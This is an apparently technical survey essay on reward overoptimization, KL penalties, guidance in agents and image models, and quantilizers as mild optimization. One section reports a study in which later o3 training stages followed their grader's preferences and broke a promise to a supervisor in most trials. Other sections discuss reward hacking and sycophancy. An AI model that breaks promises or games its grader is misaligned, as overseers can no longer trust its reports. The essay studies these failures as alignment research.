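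These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the rule about the budget only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or trained policies, and the number of nats could be very different for trained policies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models with PPO on preferences for about 1,000 instructions, for which ln *M* is only 6.9. The models' gold reward did not drop below its starting level until the divergence reached about 200 nats. Much of that divergence probably had little effect on reward.

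Wolf and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's replies, train a new reward model and optimize again. The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough prediction. If *k* rounds each cover a distance *d*/*k* and the coefficients stay the same, the total is

$$k\,R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k),$$

so the extra rounds add *bd* ln *k*. Wolf and colleagues did find that later rounds brought proxy and gold reward closer together, and after four rounds gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, however, and some overoptimization remained. The best procedure was to keep all the old comparisons and restart from the original policy every time. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward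 model. An agent that has already gone too far may therefore be hard to repair by correcting its objective.

### When true value falls, and when it doesn't

When a proxy is imperfect, true value doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every reply does no harm. With other errors, true value can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For several methods of selecting among sampled replies, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that expected true value has at most one peak under its assumptions, and gives a procedure for finding it. The procedure needs a sample of true rewards, which no optimizer has.

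According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), how often a proxy makes very large errors determines whether true value can fall under best-of-*N*, and the proxy's correlation with true value determines where the fall begins. The reference policy's behavior also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if flattery is unusually common among the reference policy's high-reward replies, stronger optimization makes it more common, whether the developer lowers β or draws more samples. This is the covariance condition from the example of the four medical replies, applied to flattery instead of true value.

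The KL divergence at which further optimization starts to make a model worse has varied widely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model that was learning to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. Its replies became longer and filled up with citations and legal jargon. The recorded KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. Training logs often average this figure over tokens. If this one was averaged that way, the divergence for whole replies would be much larger, but still small by the standards of the earlier experiments. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes without a KL penalty. At similar KL divergences, only the middle-sized model was severely overoptimized. Developers therefore cannot assume that a KL divergence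 that was safe for one system will be safe for another.

A better judge can delay the point at which further training makes the policy worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a language model judging each answer against a list of criteria. They compared a weak judge with a strong one, using a panel of three leading models as the standard. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. When the weak judge found that the policy newly satisfied a medical criterion, all three panel models disagreed 39 percent of the time early in training and 65 percent later. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one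 trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

However, the strong checker's scores did not show what people would want. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges for an overall opinion without the list of criteria, the judges preferred the untrained model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the criteria mostly rewarded mentioning things. A policy can therefore look safe on a gold curve only because the gold judge uses the same flawed criteria as training.

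Good judges are also hard to recognize in advance. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the policies trained with them were worse in seven of eight comparisons. In one of these runs, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The ranking may partly reflect the gold judge's biases, because it also answers directly. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and showed no clear preference.

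These story-writing models also lost variety, much as strongly guided images do. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge cannot detect this repetition because it compares only two stories at a time.

### Policies that respond to what the grader rewards

In all these experiments the policy drifts towards whatever the proxy overrates. A capable model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. During training this is hard to tell apart from doing what the developers want, because both usually earn the same reward.

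In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or someone else's. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and somebody else wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently on the same task, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. Documents about the grader alone would give ambiguous results, because a model might conclude that users wanted the same thing.

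They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. They then applied it to four stages of a single training run of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Most of the documents concerned trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later stages followed the grader more. Results changed little when the documents set the other parties against each other, so the later stages were not simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

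In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish the work only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but 9 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

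Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. Following a grader's preferences falls short of manipulation, but it goes beyond anything in the image experiments, where the generator has no representation of the classifier that guides it. Højmark and colleagues measured the change over the course of training, not against KL divergence, so whether a KL penalty would have slowed it is an open question. Following a grader's preferences also limits what a KL budget can guarantee, because a developer estimates KL divergence from replies to some set of prompts. If a policy behaves well on those prompts because it expects honesty to be rewarded, a small divergence there is weak evidence of how it will act when it expects something else to be rewarded.

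## What happens when guidance is used on agents and KL penalties on image models?

Guidance makes many simulated agents more successful, and a KL penalty helps an image model learn from a reward without ruining its pictures. With both methods, too much optimization pressure usually does harm. These experiments test the comparison more directly than the earlier ones because they use each method outside the field it came from. The agent experiments also measure success better than most image experiments, since a simulator can check whether the agent completed its task.

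### A policy as prior times optimality

Frans and colleagues start from recordings of often mediocre agents acting in simulated worlds. A network trained to imitate the recordings provides the reference policy π₀(*a*|*s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. The network generates each action by refining noise in steps, as a diffusion model does.

To do better than imitation, the agent needs to know which actions are better than usual. The advantage *A*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* and following the reference policy afterwards, minus the total to expect from following the reference policy all along. The new policy multiplies the prior by a function of the advantage:

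$$\pi_w(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a\mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big)^w.$$

If *f* is the exponential function, this is the tilted distribution with *w* = 1/β. More generally, Frans and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the reference policy for any bounded *f* that is never negative and never decreases. In each situation the weights never fall as the advantage rises, so reweighting cannot lower the average advantage, and a standard theorem extends this from single decisions to the whole task. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. It also compares each guided policy only with the reference, so it doesn't show that *w* = 3 beats *w* = 1.

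As in classifier-free guidance, one network learns to imitate actions given a label that marks each action as good or not, and training omits the label a tenth of the time. The researchers set the guidance scale *w* only when the agent acts, so they can try many values with one trained network. Most competing methods need a new training run for each setting.

One set of experiments labeled an action "good" whenever a separate value network estimated its advantage to be zero or more. Then *f* is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and the ideal policy is the same at every positive *w*. Changing *w* still improved results, likely because guidance doesn't match the tilted distribution. Suppose one half-refined action has a 90 percent chance of becoming good and another has a 50 percent chance. The correct weights are 0.9 and 0.5, but guidance at *w* = 3 uses 0.73 and 0.125.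 Guidance therefore steers toward actions that are safely good and away from borderline ones, which is useful when the estimated advantages are unreliable.

### Reaching goals

In another set of experiments Frans and colleagues replaced the label with a goal, such as a place in a maze, and used no value network. The network learned which actions the recorded agent took in situations from which it later reached that goal. By Bayes' rule, such a policy equals the reference policy times the probability that an action leads to the goal. So *w* = 0 is plain imitation, *w* = 1 is imitation of whoever reached the goal, and a higher *w* weights the goal more heavily. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

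| Simulated task | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 4 | 30 |
| Robot arm moving one cube, seen by camera | 13 | 37 |
| Robot arm moving two cubes, seen by camera | 10 | 7 |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 46 | 41 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 0 |

Across all 24 tasks, *w* = 3 raised the average success rate on 17, lowered it on 3 and left it unchanged on 4. Many differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The researchers also tried a two-level agent, in which one policy picks subgoals and another pursues them. Guiding both levels raised a simulated humanoid's success rate in a medium-sized maze from 23 to 64 percent, but lowered a point agent's success rate in a large maze from 75 to 57 percent. On the puzzles, which imitation almost never solved, guidance made hardly any difference.

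When Frans and colleagues tried a wider range of *w*, success generally rose with *w* but sometimes fell beyond a certain point, probably because the agent's actions had moved too far from the recorded ones. This decline is a real failure, unlike the rise in FID under strong guidance, which follows from how FID is defined.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method closer to classifier guidance, in which the gradient of a value network steers each action. More guidance helped greatly in most environments, but too much pushed actions outside the data. Performance was similar when the prior, here the reference policy, was trained on only a quarter of the recordings, provided the value network was trained on all of them.

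The useful range of *w* varies widely between tasks. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) added guidance to ordinary agents trained with PPO. The prior is what the agent tends to do when it has no information about the situation. On two simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, performance kept improving up to *w* = 20. For simulated walking bodies, the best values were around 1.1 to 1.2, and in the more complex cases performance dropped sharply at 1.3.

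The type of action probably explains much of this. The simple tasks offer only two or three possible actions, so strong guidance makes the agent settle more firmly on one of them. An agent controlling a walking body chooses forces from a continuous range, where guidance can extrapolate to a force larger than any the agent has learned to use. A prior that ignores the situation does little to prevent this, because a force that is common overall can be disastrous at a particular moment.

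### Guidance toward higher advantage

A yes-or-no label treats a slightly good action and an excellent one alike. The obvious remedy is to label each action with its estimated advantage and then ask the network for a high number. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, show why this doesn't work as one might hope. If the label *y* is the advantage plus random noise of variance σ², ordinary guidance aims at

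$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(y-A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This favours actions whose advantage *matches* the request, and penalizes better actions as much as worse ones. Zhou and Levine instead use two labels, a high one *y*₊ and a low one *y*₋, and steer along the difference between the network's suggestions for them. The squared advantages cancel:

$$-\frac{(y_+-A)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{(y_--A)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{(y_+-y_-)\,A}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

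The remainder is proportional to the advantage, so the target is the best policy under a KL penalty, with 1/β = *w*(*y*₊ − *y*₋)/σ². As with images, the match is exact for finished actions but only approximate at the noisy steps.

The advantage label had little effect on the output of networks trained in the obvious way. Zhou and Levine therefore trained a separate component for the label's effect. They also sampled seven extra actions from the reference policy for each recorded situation, so that the network could learn how better and worse actions differ there. On 26 simulated manipulation tasks, the new method generally did better than the yes-or-no method. It raised average success from 1.5 to 79.3 percent on 3×3 puzzles and from 76.5 to 91.4 percent on tasks with two blocks. On tasks in a scene with several objects, the yes-or-no method did better, with 92.9 percent success compared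 with 86.0 percent.

Too large a guidance weight usually made the new method worse too. The formula for β is little help in choosing the weight. For the single-cube tasks, Zhou and Levine used labels of 1 and −1, σ = 0.1 and *w* = 1, with advantages measured in standard deviations. With these settings, the formula gives 1/β = 200, at which the agent would nearly always take the best action its prior allows. The actual optimization is evidently much milder, since even σ = 0, for which 1/β would be infinite, worked well. In practice, Zhou and Levine chose *w* by running agents at several settings and counting successes in the simulator, which here supplies the column of true values.

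*CFG-Policy* (2026) keeps a pretrained policy frozen, trains a second one by trial and error, and combines the two using a guidance weight. The method does not need recordings of the improved behaviour.

Guidance also works without a diffusion model. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) trained a small language model to write molecules as strings of characters, given a list of desired properties. They then guided it toward 24 reward functions it had not trained on. Some were based on a single property, and others on tradeoffs between several, such as molecular weight and polar surface area. Guidance achieved rewards comparable to many steps of reinforcement learning, and the molecules stayed as varied as before.

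Increasing their guidance strength from 1 to 2 helped somewhat, and increasing it to 8 made no further difference. They had also barred any next token outside the most probable 95 percent under the unguided model, which may be why strong guidance did no damage. Reinforcement learning, which had no such limit, beat a reference score for a few reward functions. The researchers had based that score on the range of properties in the training data, and reinforcement learning beat it with valid molecules very unlike those in the data. Peysakhovich and Berman say it is unclear whether this is reward hacking or legitimate optimization. A prior that ruled out these molecules would have done so even if the optimization was legitimate.

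### Changing the KL weight after training

The same algebra lets people adjust a KL penalty after training has ended. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, take an image model *p*₀ and a copy *p*₁ that someone has trained on a reward *r* with KL penalty weight β. They then guide from the first toward the second. At *w* = 0 the program uses the original model, at *w* = 1 the trained one, and above 1 it extrapolates. If training reached its optimum, *p*₁ is proportional to *p*₀ exp(*r*/β), and so

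$$p_0(x)^{1-w}\,p_1(x)^w \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,e^{w\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a penalty weight of β/*w*, so doubling *w* has the same effect as retraining with half the penalty weight. Jin and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test where they could calculate the right answer, and the samples matched it closely.

They also applied the method to a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to draw signs with the right lettering:

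| *w* | Text accuracy (%) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5 | 5.28 |
| 1.0 | 88.6 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0 | 5.00 |

Raising *w* from 0 to 0.4 adds 24 points of accuracy and worsens looks by 0.12. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.8 adds 4 points and worsens looks by 0.20. No single setting is best, and the tradeoff gets worse as *w* rises.

Another model had been trained to make images that are hard to compress, with the aim of raising their compression ratio. The ratio rose from 1.35 at *w* = 1 to 1.43 at *w* = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at *w* = 3. It would not have fallen if the images had come from the exact tilted distribution, so either the sampler did not reproduce that distribution or the trained model had learned something other than the reward. Jin and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that for GRPO, the algorithm used to train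 the sign-drawing model, the optimum does not have the form their derivation assumes.

### Training image models with and without a penalty

Image models trained on reward alone tend to exploit it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a wide range of rewards and found that models consistently reached high scores with unrealistic pictures full of artifacts.

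The sign-drawing model comes from *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which generates a group of images for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, the model adds random noise at each denoising step to vary the images it generates. This noise also makes the KL penalty easy to compute, because each step becomes a bell curve around a predicted image. The divergence at each step is the squared distance between the trained and original models' predictions, divided by twice the variance.

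With the penalty, accuracy on prompts about object counts, colours and positions rose from 63 to 95 percent, and text accuracy rose from 59 to 92 percent. General measures of image quality hardly changed. Without the penalty, the model could reach a high reward sooner, but its pictures got worse. When the reward was a preference score, the quality measures did not fall, but the pictures became very alike.

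Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because with enough training the penalized model matched the unpenalized model's reward and still made good pictures. Gao and colleagues had concluded the opposite for language models, but the two results are compatible. In Gao's experiment, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so a penalized policy can reach a given proxy reward while staying closer to the reference. If the reward is something people want, such as correct lettering, and picture quality depends on staying close to the reference, the penalty is useful even if it doesn't increase the true value at a given distance.

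A mild penalty can even help with the main objective. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes a larger image model trained on several rewards at once. Compared with no penalty, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 reduced exploitation of the preference scores early in training and improved the final score for following complex prompts, without lowering any of the other rewards.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that the KL penalty slows learning and holds a model near a reference that is usually mediocre. In a small example with several clusters of high-reward points, a large β prevented the reward from rising and a small β made the model collapse onto too few clusters. They propose penalizing only the images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Penalizing about 10 percent of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. This is a sensible use of the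 penalty, although it would miss any error that all three reward models share.

They also replace the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training. This restores learning speed but weakens the protection, because a model can stay near each new reference and still end up far from the original.

### Which prior should the model stay near?

An image model has a different distribution at every guidance scale, so "stay close to the prior" is ambiguous. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, compare the options. Let μ₁ be the pretrained model at *w* = 1 and μ_*w* the same model at a higher scale. Splitting the logarithm in the KL term gives

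$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu_w) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[r+\beta\ln\frac{\mu_w}{\mu_1}\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu_1).$$

Staying close to the guided model is thus the same as staying close to the unguided one while earning an extra reward for pictures that guidance makes more likely. This extra reward is useful when the main reward measures only object counts or lettering, not how the picture looks.

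The evidence for the guided reference is mixed. After training on object counts and positions, the model with a guided reference scored 0.97 on a separate preference measure, compared with 0.54 for the model with an unguided one. But the model with the unguided reference also made its test pictures without guidance, and guidance at test time alone raises the untrained model's score from −0.50 to 0.92. In the lettering experiment, where both models used guidance when tested, the guided reference gave better text accuracy (97 percent against 94) but a slightly lower preference score (0.79 against 0.83).

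Before training, a preference model rated pictures made at four guidance scales: −0.76 at *w* = 1, 7.46 at 2, 9.96 at 4.5 and 10.04 at 6. Training with a reference at either of the two higher scales worked best at first. After 150 steps, however, the pictures from the run at 6 became oversaturated and its results dropped sharply, while the run at 4.5 stayed stable. Someone choosing the reference by preference score alone would have picked 6.

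A penalty also can't make up for a bad training method. All of these runs included a fixed penalty for departing from the pretrained model. In one of them, Cao and colleagues used an update rule that kept pushing the model past the good examples it was meant to imitate. For the first 100 steps, the model's text accuracy rose quickly while its picture quality on other prompts fell. Then text accuracy collapsed too, ending at 34 percent. The fall in picture quality gave an early warning only because the researchers were measuring it without training on it.

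### Correct goals and incomplete ones

In most of the agent experiments, the agent had the correct goal, which was to reach a place the researchers had chosen, and the simulator counted how often it did. The errors were in the estimates of which actions would get it there. So the decline under strong guidance is evidence about an agent that pursues the right goal with faulty predictions, but only indirect evidence about an agent with slightly wrong values.

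The image experiments come closer to Yudkowsky's examples, in which a mind has most human values but lacks one. A reward for correct lettering leaves out nearly everything else that people want from a picture. A model trained on this reward loses those other qualities without a KL penalty, but keeps most of them with one. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that a prior can make up for what an objective omits.

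The KL penalty works here because the prior already has the qualities that the reward omits. The pretrained model made attractive pictures before anyone rewarded it for lettering, so staying close to it kept the pictures attractive. The penalty would not help with a quality missing from both the reward and the pretrained model's pictures. The researchers could also find the right setting by going past it, since a failed run only used some computing time and produced ugly pictures of signs.

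## What is mild optimization, and are these methods cases of it?

Guidance and KL-penalized training count as mild optimization in a broad sense, because they pursue an objective but stop well short of its maximum. They protect less than the quantilizer, which caps how much more probable any single action can become. A KL penalty limits only an average, so one bad action can become enormously more probable while the average stays small.

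### Doing enough and then stopping

Yudkowsky's Arbital encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A maximizer has a reason to continue even if its goal is only that at least one car be pink, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It might paint every car it can reach to raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

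Satisficing, which means accepting any plan that scores above some threshold, doesn't rule out extreme plans, because they also pass. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which meets the threshold. A satisficer could also hand the job to a maximizer, since that plan would pass too. Penalizing side effects doesn't rule out extreme plans either, since a system could go to extreme lengths to minimize its side effects.

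Taylor and colleagues describe early stopping in machine learning as an ad hoc kind of mild optimization. They also note that many AI systems are mild only because they are weak, so this protection disappears as the systems improve. In 2016 they did not know how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because it was unclear how to measure optimization. Divergence from a learned prior is one possible measure.

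### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, the first author of that survey, had already designed the quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. The design starts from a prior π₀ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* as measured by the prior, and picks among them at random:

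$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.) At *q* = 1 the agent imitates the prior, and as *q* approaches zero it takes the best action the prior allows.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does. The designers may know nothing about *c* except that it is never negative. No action is more than 1/*q* times as probable as under the prior, so

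$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

With *q* = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times what the prior alone would cause. A disaster's probability of one in a million under the prior becomes at most one in ten thousand. Every action the agent might take is exactly 100 times more probable than under the prior, so the KL divergence from the prior is ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

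Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a policy gave some action more than 1/*q* times its prior probability, a harm function that was zero everywhere except at that action would break the guarantee. Every policy that keeps the guarantee must therefore give each action at most 1/*q* times its prior probability. Under that cap, a policy maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

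In the medical chatbot example, the tilted distribution at β = 1 was 3.46 nats from the reference policy. It gave the dangerous reply 58 percent of the time, for an average true value of −5.37. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a *q* of about 0.031. It gives the dangerous reply 3.2 percent of the time and the excellent reply otherwise, for an average true value of about 1.6. Because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of replies by proxy reward, the dangerous reply is no more likely with a proxy reward of 8 than with 2.1. But if the dangerous reply had a true value of −100, the quantilizer would still do badly, with an average of about −1.2.

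### How much less exact the values can be

Mild optimization would answer the worry about fragile values if the worst harm comes from extreme actions. A maximizer needs values that are right nearly everywhere, because it seeks out the places where they are too generous. A quantilizer only needs values that are right on average over what its prior would do. Suppose the proxy utility *U* differs from the true value *V* by ε on average under the prior. The size of the difference is never negative, so the guarantee applies to it as it does to any other harm:

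$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

For example, suppose the proxy utility of actions drawn from the prior is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.01.

| *q* | Average proxy utility | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
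| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best near *q* = 0.03. If the average error were ten times smaller, the best *q* would be about 0.003, so more accurate values justify stronger optimization. The guarantee describes the worst case, so the true value might keep rising well past the point where the guarantee falls sharply.

One proposal for building such agents sets *q* in roughly this way, by testing the learned values on held-out examples of ordinary behavior. According to this proposal, soft optimization allows the learned values to be less accurate. Developers could give an approximate description of a single task, without specifying all of human values, as long as the system also learned where the description was unreliable. Learning where it is unreliable should be easier than learning the values themselves, since a simple rule like "be less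 certain the further you are from the training examples" might be enough.

This would partly solve a problem from the medical example, where finding the best setting required knowing the true value of every reply. Here developers need only the average error on ordinary actions, which people can often judge. Rare disasters are still hard to catch. An action with a probability of one in a million and a harm of 10,000 adds 0.01 to the average error, which is the entire amount assumed in the table, but a test on 100,000 ordinary actions would probably miss it.

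### Four rules on one scale

Best-of-*n* sampling is close to quantilization. It must return one of its *n* draws, and the chance that a given reply is among them is at most *n* times its prior probability. So best-of-100, like a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, can make a reply at most 100 times as likely as it was under the prior. Researchers usually give the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the prior as ln *n* − 1 + 1/*n*, which is 3.6 nats for *n* = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound. The divergence is about one nat lower than the quantilizer's because best-of-100 returns a reply from outside the top 1 percent about 37 percent of the time.

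Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* experiments were therefore close to experiments on quantilizers, and the researchers also found overoptimization. Their largest *n* was 60,000, and a cap that high permits a great deal of harm.

Conditioning on success also limits how much more probable an action can become. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of action *a* by *P*(success | *a*)/*P*(success), which cannot exceed 1/*P*(success). A quantilizer is the special case in which "success" means landing in the top fraction *q*. Idealized guidance at *w* = 1 is another case, so if one image in a thousand fits the label, no image becomes more than a thousand times as probable. At *w* = 2, the cap can be as high as a million.

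A KL penalty multiplies the prior probability by exp(*r*/β)/*Z*. If rewards have a maximum, this factor has one too, but that maximum depends on the reward model's scores, not on a number the developer chose. The penalty directly controls the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities.

*renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places these rules on a single scale using Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

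$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence, and penalizing it produces the tilted distribution. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and penalizing it produces a quantilizer. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where

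$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-1\right)^2.$$

The χ² divergence squares the ratios where KL divergence takes their logarithms, so it penalizes a single very large ratio much more heavily.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats at every order, so 4.6 nats is a fair limit for comparing the orders. For each order, the table gives the highest probability that a rare disaster could reach under a policy whose divergence of that order is at most 4.6 nats.

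| What the limit applies to | Disaster with prior 1 in a million | Disaster with prior 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio (order ∞) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| χ² divergence (order 2) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL divergence (order 1) | 38 in 100 | 18 in 100 |

The KL figures assume a proxy reward that rates the disaster far above everything else, and they don't show how often real rewards go that wrong. But the comparison does show that a KL divergence of a few nats is not in itself evidence of mildness. Russo (2026) proved the general pattern in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Under a fixed limit on the divergence, the highest probability that an action with prior probability δ can receive shrinks like √δ for χ² divergence, but only like 1/ln(1/δ) for KL.

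A method that picks the single output with the best weighted sum of objective and prior has no useful cap, because it gives probability 1 to an output that the prior might almost never produce. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such methods can suffer unlimited losses when there are very many possible actions. DGN-AM and the other image methods that search for a peak are of this kind, so they aren't mild in the quantilizer's sense, even when their pictures look fairly realistic.

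People can also combine a cap with a softer preference for high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that approximates the tilted distribution by drawing *N* replies and picking one with probability proportional to exp(*r*/β). No reply can become more than *N* times as probable as it was under the original model. In the paper's experiment with a small language model and a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-*N* got worse at large *N*, and the softer rule reduced the decline.

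### Imitating successes

Developers often improve a model by collecting its attempts at a task, keeping the successful ones and training the model to imitate them. Russo asked what optimization problem this solves. For a single decision, let *s*(*a*) be the chance that action *a* succeeds. The new policy is π₀(*a*)*s*(*a*) divided by the prior's average success rate, and its own success rate is E[*s*²]/E[*s*], with both averages under the prior. The relative improvement is then

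$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s]^2}-1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s]^2} = \chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where π₊ is the new policy. It moves away from the prior by exactly as much as it improves. Russo also proved a version for tasks with many steps, in which imitating successes gives the largest first-order improvement possible within a certain χ² distance of the old policy. The developer does not choose this distance. It depends on how much the choice of action affects success.

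The exact version of the method can be extremely cautious, and when it fails, it does so by barely changing the agent's behavior. In Russo's example, an agent chooses with equal probability between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Imitating its successes raises its overall success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible gain.

This reassurance depends on a correct definition of success. Russo simulated 100 options, of which 99 had an average payoff of 0.5, with many very high and very low results, and one reliably gave about 0.9. Counting only payoffs above a fairly high threshold as successes helped the agent find the reliable option. When the threshold was too high, the agent favoured volatile options that occasionally gave very high payoffs, and its average payoff fell below its starting level. The probability cap still held, but it didn't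 prevent this because success was wrongly defined. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this particular mistake because it ranks actions by expected utility rather than by their individual outcomes.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the prior, so it is weak if the prior's own expected harm is large. MIRI mentions that this could happen if ordinary actions have very good or very bad effects. Suppose half of all ordinary decisions do a hidden good of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. Imitating people would have an average effect of zero, but a quantilizer whose ranking happened to favour the harmful half would do 1,000 of harm per decision. Carey proved that if the effects missing from the stated objective can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

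Repetition also weakens quantilization's cap on how much more probable an outcome can become. Each decision at *q* = 0.01 can make an option up to 100 times as probable as under the prior, so three independent decisions can make a particular sequence a million times as probable. In an extreme thought experiment, a trading program decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and each choice becomes at most twice as probable as before. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the recording as software, which could be a dangerous AI system. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once would restore the cap. Best-of-*n* has the same problem when it selects each block of a reply in turn. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, the bound on KL divergence is then multiplied by the expected number of blocks.

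Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot was meant to travel forward without falling, but it earned its proxy reward by leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers achieved more true reward than ordinary agents in all three tasks.

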